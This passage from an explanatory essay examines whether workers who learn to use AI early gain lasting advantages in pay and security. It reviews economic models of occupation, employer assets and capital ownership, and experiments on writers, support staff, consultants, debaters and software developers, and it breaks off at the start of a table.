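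The most important assumption for the question of who adapts, though, is that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt relax it in a second set of results. There, using AI takes up part of a worker's output, to account for time, training and reorganisation, and employers adopt it for a worker only when the gain exceeds this loss. From surveys of who used AI at work in 2024, they estimate the loss at 28% of output for the slowest learners and 22% for the fastest.

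With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls in the moderate scenario, but by 15% instead of 24%, and the average wage gain drops from 27.6% to 0.3%. When the average barely moves, pay can hardly become more equal unless some better-paid workers earn less than they would have without AI.

### Easier tools and late starters

Althoff and Reichardt suggest that adoption costs may fall as the technology matures. If they do, outcomes should move back towards their more optimistic results, which is why the ease-of-use argument matters. However, their model doesn't distinguish between early and late starters, so it can't show whether late starters catch up.

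Late adopters may catch up because better tools can make part of early users' skill unnecessary. Someone who spent 2023 learning to break a project into small requests has less of an advantage once an agent can plan the steps itself. A beginner can also start with the newest model, and METR's experiment suggests how much that can matter.

But a new tool narrows the gap only if it raises a beginner's output by more than an experienced user's. In the earlier example, a year of practice had raised Ana's output by 17.3% when Ben was about to start. Suppose a new tool lets any beginner produce 15% more straight away and makes no difference to Ana. Ben then starts only 2.3 points behind her. If the tool instead raises Ana's gain to 40%, because she knows how to run several agents at once and check their work, Ben still gets his 15% but starts 25 points behind.

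If they do, AI skill stops being scarce and no longer earns extra pay. Late starters would then catch up partly because early users lost that extra pay, not because their own pay rose to match. Even with a simpler tool, Ana would still hold the senior post she won while she was ahead.

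## The case that adapting matters less than occupation, employer and ownership

People who take the third view think that pay and security will depend mainly on a worker's job, career stage and employer, and on who owns the technology. They expect many of the lasting differences to be like the one between Ana and Ben, where her senior post keeps her pay above his even after he has matched her skill. Learning to use AI well may still help someone compete with colleagues, but it has much less influence on how many jobs there are.

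### Thirty workers and 300 units

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 workers each translate 10 reports a week, and that customers want only 300 a week in total. AI raises output by 50% for anyone who learns to use it.

If one of the thirty workers learns to use AI, the team can produce 305 reports, five more than the firm needs. Probably nobody loses a job, and that worker would be the last to be cut. If fifteen learn, they produce 225 reports, and the firm needs only seven or eight of the other fifteen for the remaining 75, so workers who use AI replace workers who don't. But if all thirty learn, the firm needs only 20 people, and ten competent AI users lose their jobs. Adapting was still good advice for each of the ten, because refusing to learn would not have made them safer, but it didn't protect the group.

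The outcome changes if lower prices attract more business. The price elasticity of demand measures this response. At an elasticity of 1, sales rise just enough after a price cut to keep customers' total spending the same, and at 2 they rise by much more. Each report now takes a third less labour, so suppose its price falls by a third.

| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold | Workers needed at 15 reports each |
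|---|---|---|
| 0 (demand stays at 300) | 300 | 20 |
| 1 | 450 | 30 |
| 2 | 675 | 45 |

For an elasticity of ε, the firm needs 30 × 1.5^(ε − 1) workers. This formula assumes that labour is the only cost, AI is free, wages and hours stay the same, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price and that every report still needs a translator.

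The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If labour is only half the cost of a report, the price falls by a sixth instead of a third. With an elasticity of 2, the firm then sells 432 reports and needs about 29 workers, so it loses about one job instead of gaining fifteen.

### Occupation and career stage

The hope that AI will even out differences between workers rests largely on experiments in which everyone does the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that people at different levels of a real workplace seldom do the same work. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. Even if AI helps weak drafters more than strong ones, the firm might decide that it needs fewer associates. An experiment that gives each participant a task and a tool can't detect that decision. Hiring of young workers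 appears to have slowed in occupations exposed to AI, though economists disagree about the cause.

Gains may also differ between occupations. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, an early reply to Autor's hopeful argument, warned that AI might raise productivity most in occupations that already pay well. Lichtinger's research with Hosseini predicts this too, but it also predicts that AI will make skilled occupations easier to enter, which would narrow pay gaps. It is therefore unclear whether differences between occupations will add to inequality overall. Either way, occupation could matter a lot for an individual worker, and it is much harder to change than whether they use a chatbot.

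### Employers with scarce assets

Two people with the same job and AI skill may still do very differently if one works for a firm that can get more out of the technology. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents a model in which this happens because AI makes workers more alike.

In the model, AI gives everyone the same draft, and each worker improves it according to their ability. Suppose an expert produces 100 units unaided and a novice 60. If AI adds 40 to each, they produce 140 and 100, and the expert's lead shrinks from 67% to 40%. Skill then distinguishes workers less, so more of the value goes to assets that few firms have and AI can't copy, such as private data, computing power, distribution networks and well-organised routines. With the values Chen and Meng drew from earlier studies, a firm with twice as much of these assets as a rival makes about 25% more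 profit before AI and 65% more after. Firms pass on some of their profits in pay, so pay gaps between firms widen while gaps within them narrow.

Which effect is larger depends on how much profit firms share with workers. Chen and Meng measure pay inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone is paid the same, to 100, when one person receives all the pay. If a 10% rise in profit raises pay by 0.7%, AI lowers the coefficient by 1.2 points. If the same rise in profit raises pay by 2.5%, AI raises the coefficient by 1.5 points. In the model, pay is most equal when firms share nothing, but the coefficient leaves out the profit that owners keep.

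Chen and Meng's central estimate, a rise of 0.5 points, is weak evidence because that figure was one of the targets they fitted the model to. Without that target, the model gives a fall of 0.9 points. They describe their contribution as a mechanism, "not a verdict on the sign".

The mechanism also depends on AI continuing to reward large investments. If free or cheap AI lets small firms do what large ones do, the advantage of asset-rich firms shrinks, and in the model AI narrows pay gaps however much firms share. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Barr says AI could become a cheap commodity, or a few firms could have much better access to it than the rest, whose employees would then fall steadily behind. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that leading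 firms were attracting a rising share of AI specialists, which is one sign of concentration. But an ordinary firm can rent the AI systems that specialists build without hiring any specialists itself.

Chen and Meng's model also gives a reason good AI users might struggle to get hired. When everyone's work looks polished, employers find it harder to tell who is capable, so they may rely more on degrees and other credentials, which would favour people who already have them. Nobody has yet tested whether AI has this effect.

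### Income from owning things

In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that AI may make pay more equal, but argues that when it takes over a task, some of the income from that task moves from the worker to the owners of capital. A junior accountant might catch up with a senior one while both fall behind people who live on investments. Leigh adds that firms used to buy their own machinery and computers, whereas many now rent AI from a handful of providers, who could end up collecting something like a toll from the whole economy. That would happen only if competition between the providers didn't drive their prices down.

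Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) used survey data on 28,588 employees in the United Kingdom for *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The best-paid tenth also had the most wealth and kept more of it in assets such as shares, which are risky but tend to earn more.

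Rockall and colleagues then modelled what would happen if AI displaced labour on the scale of earlier automation. The Gini coefficient for wages fell by 1.73 points, because well-paid workers lost tasks and low-paid workers gained from a more productive economy. The coefficient for wealth rose by 7.18 points, because returns on capital went up. In the same model, the earlier automation of routine work had raised both. If AI also makes well-paid workers more productive at the tasks they keep, wage inequality falls by less, or perhaps not at all, while wealth inequality still rises.

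Workers who adapt equally well to AI can fare differently because of what they own. Suppose two lawyers are equally good with AI and both of their salaries fall by $5,000. One has no savings, while the other has $1 million in shares. If the return on those shares rises by one percentage point, their owner gains $10,000 and ends up $5,000 better off despite the pay cut. Few workers own that much. According to Barr, the poorer half of US households own less than 3% of the country's wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that ownership of AI services will be even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general.

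This is a serious argument about inequality, but only a partial answer to the question about adapting. The predicted divide is between people with capital and people without it, but there could also be a divide between good AI users and the rest among people who live on wages.

### If agents do the whole job

So far, AI has been a tool that somebody has to operate. Skill at instructing and checking an agent is valuable only while the agent needs instructions and checks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a likely sequence in which early users with scarce skills gain first, then lose that advantage as the tools improve. Eventually the task needs few people of any kind. Inequality within the task then declines, but many people who used to earn a living from it no longer can.

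Agents still need a lot of help, as OpenAI's experience with longer research tasks illustrates, but Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Economic Policy Framework* that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and contrasted this with the finding by the company's own head of economics that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market. Both could be right, since Amodei was talking about much more capable systems.

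*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, models three possible paths to 2030. It divides US workers into knowledge workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) and everyone else. In the model, AI directly affects only knowledge work.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
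| Share of all tasks in the economy done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that which AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

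In the extreme scenario, an electrician who has never used a chatbot does far better than the average knowledge worker. A knowledge worker would have to earn 13% more than the group's average just to match what that average would have been without AI. It also isn't easy for a knowledge worker to become an electrician. In past US data, unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside knowledge work only 10% of the time.

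The 11.5% fall depends on how quickly wages adjust. If they adjust at once, knowledge workers' wages end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of knowledge workers are unemployed. If wages hardly adjust, 24% are out of work, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. When wages fall for everyone, a skilled AI user needs a large premium to escape the loss. If firms cut jobs instead, a worker who is somewhat better with AI than a colleague might keep a job that the colleague loses.

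The model can't show whether this happens, because it assigns everyone in a group the same wage. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the electrician too.

The scenarios also partly answer the argument about ownership. In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to capital. This is partly because the economy can't build data centres and other equipment fast enough. If capital could grow without investors requiring a higher return, average wages would be 30% higher than without AI, instead of 10%. In standard economic models, capital eventually does grow this way, and workers then get the gains. But when the supply of capital responds slowly, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9% lower than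 without AI, and the adjustment may take up much of a fifty-year-old's remaining working life.

### Demand, new tasks and judgement

The most direct objection is that cheaper work may create more demand for it. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. For all thirty workers to keep their jobs, sales must grow by at least as much as output per worker. A 50% increase in sales may be realistic for translated reports. But if agents let each translator produce ten times as many, customers would have to buy ten times as many, and at some point they will have all the reports they can read. More demand also doesn't help translators if agents produce the extra reports alone.

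Barr gives spreadsheets as an example of a technology that made accountants more productive instead of replacing them. But the number of accounting clerks fell, according to Autor and Thompson's data. Growing demand can preserve a profession even when some of the people who work alongside it lose their jobs.

Another reply is that technology creates new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues cite research suggesting that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and appeared at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. For this to protect workers from AI, new tasks must appear about as fast as old ones disappear, and people must do them better or more cheaply than an agent can. Unlike earlier machines, an agent can sometimes pick up a new task from a written description, so a new kind of work might employ people only briefly before AI takes it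 over.

Human judgement might also stay scarce after AI has made most other office work cheap. Someone still has to decide what is worth doing, notice the unusual case, and take responsibility when the answer is wrong. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, consider how AI's effects on prediction and judgement could change wages, and their scenarios range from higher living standards to mass unemployment among professionals. For workers to get the better outcome, AI must stay worse at judgement than people, or customers and the law must require a person. There must also be enough demand for judgement, since one experienced lawyer who can supervise twenty AI agents may leave little work for other lawyers.

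Most people also acquire judgement by spending years on the simpler tasks that AI agents are becoming able to do. If firms stop giving those tasks to juniors, judgement may remain scarce and well paid, but the benefit would go mainly to people who were established before AI arrived.

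## Experiments in which less skilled workers gained most

Researchers have tested whether AI narrows differences between workers by giving it to some but not others, and comparing how much strong and weak workers gain. Most of these studies have found that less skilled or less experienced people gained more. The gap may narrow because weaker workers learn better methods from the tool, because they hand in its work in place of their own, or because the strongest workers get worse. These would affect careers very differently, so it matters how the gap narrowed as well as by how much.

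### Writing with an early ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang ran one of the earliest experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in January and February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and ran on GPT-3.5. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each wrote two short pieces typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone was supposed to write the first piece without AI, and half then got access to ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the pieces without knowing who had access.

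On the second piece, people with access to ChatGPT took about 16 minutes, compared with 27 for those without it, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. To see who gained most, Noy and Zhang compared each person's two grades. People without ChatGPT who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The correlation between their grades was 0.41, compared with only 0.14 for people with ChatGPT (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one or two points on a seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. People with high first grades saved as much time but kept roughly the same grade.

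The way participants worked makes this result less encouraging. A third of those with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in its text. ChatGPT users got no better grades than unedited ChatGPT output. So the gap between good and bad writers shrank largely because ChatGPT had written most of the second pieces. An employer who noticed this might decide to hire fewer writers, good or bad.

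People given access to ChatGPT in the experiment were also more likely to use it afterwards. Two weeks later, 34% of them said they had used it for their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%, so use had grown in both groups but the gap had hardly changed. This fits Ma et al.'s "belief trap", in which people underrate tools they haven't tried, although two months is too short to show that the gap would last.

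### Consultants and software developers

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested a more capable model, GPT-4, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that on tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more work, were 25.1% faster, and improved the quality of their work by more than 40%.

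Consultants who had started in the lower half improved their performance by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. If the two halves had begun with average scores of 4 and 6 out of 10, for example, they would have ended at about 5.7 and 7.0. The stronger consultants would still have been ahead, but the gap would have shrunk by about a third.

In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, and that less experienced developers gained more. The developers were doing their normal jobs, so the result is less likely to depend on researchers choosing a task that suited AI. However, a count of completed tasks doesn't show how difficult or valuable each one was.

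### Learning from the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI can teach weaker workers better methods. It studied 5,172 customer support workers for one company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, and workers could use, edit or ignore them.

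The company didn't choose these workers at random. Before they got the assistant, they already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among workers who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences and found that the assistant raised problems resolved per hour by 15%. Without controls for individual differences and experience, the estimate was 24%, so selection could have greatly exaggerated the assistant's effect.

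Output rose 36% for the least skilled fifth of workers, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change in output and a small decline in quality. New workers also gained much more than experienced ones. With the assistant, people two months into the job did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Less skilled workers probably gained most because the assistant spread the best workers' methods. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of top performers, who tend to ask more questions before offering a solution. Once the assistant was in use, weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. The best workers had less to learn from suggestions based on what they already did.

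During software outages, workers who had used the assistant for a few months still finished conversations faster than they had before it was introduced. This held for those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not for those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that at least some workers had learned from the suggestions rather than just copying them.

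Workers in the study who got the assistant in their fifth month then improved along much the same path as colleagues who'd had it since they joined. People with more than a year's experience initially followed 30% of its suggestions and newer workers 37%, but this difference disappeared within five months. Catching up may have been unusually easy, though, because the suggestions appeared automatically and nobody had to work out what to ask.

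### When the best workers get worse

Another experiment in customer support found more levelling, but some of it came from top performers getting worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on the company's Qwen models that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

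Customers rated their conversations from one to five. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers whose earlier ratings were lowest, and reduced it by 0.28 points for the fifth whose earlier ratings were highest. About a quarter of the narrowing between these groups came from the drop in the top group's ratings. Among workers with the assistant, the top group's lead fell from about 1.8 points to 0.9.

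The best workers' habits may explain the decline. Alibaba's support workers handle several conversations at once, and the top group seem to have spent more time away from each one when they used AI. They also replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The statistical evidence that they spent more time away is fairly weak, but the three changes are consistent with each other.

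Weaker workers got better ratings but didn't solve more problems. Their customers were about as likely as before to return with the same issue within three days. Alibaba's rules still determined which solutions its staff could offer, so AI could make conversations smoother without giving staff new ways to help.

Workers could choose whether to use the assistant's suggestions. Ni and colleagues also found that, on average, the weakest fifth used them in 39% of their conversations and the strongest fifth in 18%, so the best workers are not always the keenest adopters. However, the assistant was already on everyone's screen, so workers didn't have to find a tool, pay for it or get permission.

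### Closing an education gap in Argentina

People at the same firm have often been hired in similar ways, so studies within firms can't reveal much about differences between people with very different levels of education. To study those differences, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in Argentina. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further qualification, if they had started one. The other 654 had completed more than half of one, and most had finished it.

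Participants played an employee whose boss had emailed about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to study a short report containing text, a chart and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. The task required no specialist knowledge. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The experiment ran from September to November 2025, and its tool was newer than those in the earlier studies but well behind today's models.

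An AI model graded each reply ten times, and Cruces and colleagues used the average. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Two students graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had been given access to AI, and their marks closely matched the AI model's.

The table gives scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread around their average. Zero is the average for less educated people without AI. In the follow-up, everyone answered a short set of questions without AI.

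| | Less educated | Better educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause of the problem, without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem, with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Follow-up score, people who'd had no AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up score, people who'd had AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

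AI helped both groups but helped the less educated more, narrowing the gap in task scores by three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average better-educated person would beat about 71% of the less educated group when nobody had AI, and about 55% when everyone did. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

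Among people with AI, only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the better educated scored in the top range, so the smaller gap in scores wasn't simply the result of AI making the task so easy that almost everyone got full marks. AI did not narrow the gap in speed. It saved the less educated group about a minute and the better educated group a minute and a half, a difference that could be due to chance.

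Better-educated and less educated people used the assistant about equally, sending almost three messages each on average. But better-educated people gave more specific instructions and more often combined the AI's text with their own, while less educated people were ten percentage points more likely to paste its text in unchanged. These differences were modest, but they may help explain why some of the gap remained, and they suggest that equal access doesn't produce equal AI skill.

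### What people could do without the assistant

As soon as they had finished, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. In one question, the boss asked what had caused the problem. Among less educated people, those who'd had AI did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who hadn't. The better educated group's gain of 0.071 could easily be chance. So using AI didn't leave people worse off on average, but a gap of 0.200 remained between the education groups, and the data can't show whether AI had narrowed it.

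In March 2026, Cruces and colleagues interpreted the follow-up mainly using these averages. In the latest version of the paper, they also consider how people worked, grouping everyone who had access to AI by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the typical participant and by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with.

| People with access to AI | Task score | Follow-up score |
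|---|---|---|
| More time, more AI help | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Less time, more AI help | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| More time, less AI help | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less time, less AI help | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who asked the assistant for a lot of help submitted good replies whether or not they took their time. But those who had worked quickly did much worse once the assistant was gone. Cruces and colleagues conclude that heavy use of AI leads to much better performance afterward only when people also put sustained effort into the task.

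Their numbers support a simpler reading, that effort mattered most however much people used AI. People who spent more time scored about 0.65 higher on the follow-up, among both heavy and light users. Those who asked for more help scored only about 0.2 higher, whether they worked quickly or slowly. People chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful or more interested to begin with. Cruces and colleagues found similar results after accounting for education, age and work experience, but they couldn't account for traits such as carefulness or interest.

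The follow-up also came immediately and covered a problem that people had just worked on, so it measured how well they understood and remembered that problem rather than whether they had become better at solving others. The outages at the support company are better evidence of lasting learning because workers there were helping new customers, sometimes months after they had started using AI.

### Same task, equal access and no data on pay

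These experiments compare people doing the same work, and the online ones used tasks that suited AI. Noy and Zhang's assignments fitted into a short prompt and required no knowledge of a particular company. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their employer's products or customers. An experienced employee can supply that information and a new one often can't, so AI might help the experienced employee more. Some studies have found larger gains for stronger workers, and Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers that allows for both patterns.

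None of these studies gave people an AI agent that could complete a long task by itself. In the Argentine study, AI was especially useful for organising information and writing clearly, which less educated participants found harder. Cruces and colleagues warn that the equalising effect could weaken or reverse as AI becomes more capable.

Experiments also give people access to AI, whereas in most jobs somebody has to choose to use it. The Argentine results can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that a share *h* of better-educated workers and a share *l* of less educated workers get access to AI, and that they gain as much as the people in the experiment did. The average gap between the two groups is then

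0.548 + 0.834*h* − 1.242*l*.

If everyone has access to AI, the gap is 0.14. But if 80% of better educated workers and 40% of less educated workers have access, the gap is 0.72, which is larger than if nobody had AI. On these numbers, AI widens the gap whenever less educated workers get access at less than about two-thirds the rate of better educated workers.

None of these experiments measured whether AI changed what people earned in their regular jobs. The bonuses in the Argentine study illustrate why better work may not lead to better pay. Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received the full bonus, the middle third received half, and the bottom third received nothing. So AI greatly improved people's replies but had no effect on their average bonus. The researchers chose this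 rule partly for fairness, but a firm that promotes a fixed number of recruits each year would likewise promote no more of them if AI made them all better.

Managers at the support company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. Workers who improved with AI may therefore have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on individual pay. They also point out that a company whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or try to develop AI that replaces them.

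Zhang told MIT News in 2023 that researchers still had to find out whether AI would raise the pay of low earners or high earners. The answer depends partly on how firms organise the work. Noy and Zhang ask whether the best way to produce advertising with ChatGPT is to have one senior manager direct it or ten junior employees write prompts and edit the results.

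## Settings in which experienced workers gained most, and why results differ

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent experiments on who gains from AI. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them and widened it in the other three, which covered investment analysis, running a small business and debating. Studies of software developers have found both effects, and they are especially relevant because developers were among the first people to work with agents.

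### Business advice and debating

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, in which researchers randomly gave some of them a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. They tracked revenue and profit over five months instead of grading a piece of work, so the results could include money that participants lost by following bad advice.

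The assistant had no clear effect on average. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it made people whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, an assistant might tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices and advertise more. An owner who knows the shop's margins would advertise without cutting prices, whereas one who doesn't might do both and lose money on every sale.

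*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested ChatGPT in a debating competition with 142 students at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. Nobody could use AI in the first round. A random half of the students then had 20 minutes of training with ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the later rounds, which covered topics such as rent control. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

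ChatGPT improved the debate performance of students on merit scholarships by 12%. Other students improved by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. When the students were instead grouped by first-round score, the top half gained 5.2% and the bottom half gained nothing. Weaker debaters presented their positions more clearly with ChatGPT, but their evidence, rhetoric and rebuttals didn't significantly improve.

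Roldán-Monés suggests that this happened because students can't paste an answer into a live debate. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a weak writer could submit ChatGPT's text and receive the grade it earned, but a debater has to pick out a good argument, understand it, and defend it against an opponent a few minutes later. The debate experiment was small, and fewer than half of the students had used ChatGPT before. Stronger students may have just learned to use it faster, in which case some of their advantage could fade with practice.

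### Developers by years of experience

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study in which experienced workers gained most. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US developers contributed in the programming language Python.

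Daniotti and colleagues then compared each US developer's output at different times. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project. The rise was 6.2% among senior developers, while early-career developers had no significant gain. Yet AI wrote 37% of the code from people who had just joined GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Beginners therefore used AI most but gained least, which is evidence against the view that frequent use determines who benefits. Daniotti and colleagues think senior developers may be quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes.

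The comparison wasn't an experiment, and people may use more AI in quarters when they are busier anyway. Time on GitHub is a rough measure of experience, and the number of commits doesn't measure their quality. But mistakes in recognising AI-written code probably make the estimated gains too small.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a study inside one company, found larger gains for junior engineers. The table shows how engineers' productivity changed after the company introduced AI tools.

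| Engineers | Heavy users | Light users | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | +77% | −8% | 85 |
| Mid-level | +45% | −12% | 57 |
| Senior | +44% | −15% | 59 |

At every level, the gap between heavy and light users is larger than the gap between juniors and seniors who used the tools equally. Adapting may matter more than experience, but differences in workload could also explain this pattern. Engineers who have more code to write will also use a coding tool more, so a busy period could raise both use and output. The light users' figures make this explanation more plausible, since there is no obvious reason why ignoring a new tool should make a senior engineer 15% less productive than before. The study matched engineers on their past output, but that doesn't solve the problem if their workloads changed later.

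*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found five studies in which junior developers gained more. The results for senior developers ranged from smaller gains to lower productivity, though in one study only experienced developers benefited. Previous practice with AI tools mostly helped, and benefits tended to be smaller on more complex tasks.

Experience may matter more with agents than it did with earlier tools. Plushcap, a website that summarises companies' blog posts, describes a study of the coding tool Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't. After Cursor made its agent the default, organisations accepted 39% more code changes into their projects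 each week. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, less experienced developers accepted more.

Accepting more code doesn't prove that a developer got more done. But experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding, and a clear plan gives an agent a better chance of producing code worth accepting.

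An Anthropic study from June 2026 covered about 235,000 people who used coding agents. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online guide, novices had a verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. These figures show how well people did with an agent, not how much it helped them. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time without it and experts 20%, for instance, then novices gained more, even though experts still succeeded about twice as often. The narrow range above novice level suggests that basic competence makes more difference than mastery, which would be good news for people who start late.

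### METR's studies of experienced developers

The best-known evidence against AI helping experienced workers is now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Random assignment determined whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

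The developers' expertise was part of the reason AI slowed them down. It slowed them more on issues they knew well, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. They accepted less than 44% of what it produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours with it. The trial had no junior developers, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

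METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance, since the plausible ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, including one who avoided anything AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. This is a general problem for research on who adapts to AI, because the most committed users are the hardest to persuade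 to work without it.

METR therefore also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The typical respondent believed AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't need. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, which fits the idea of a growing advantage. But METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

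### More code, but not as many more releases

An AI user who produces much more code may not deliver much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. It matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations, relative to output before.

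| Measure of output | Output after adopting the tools |
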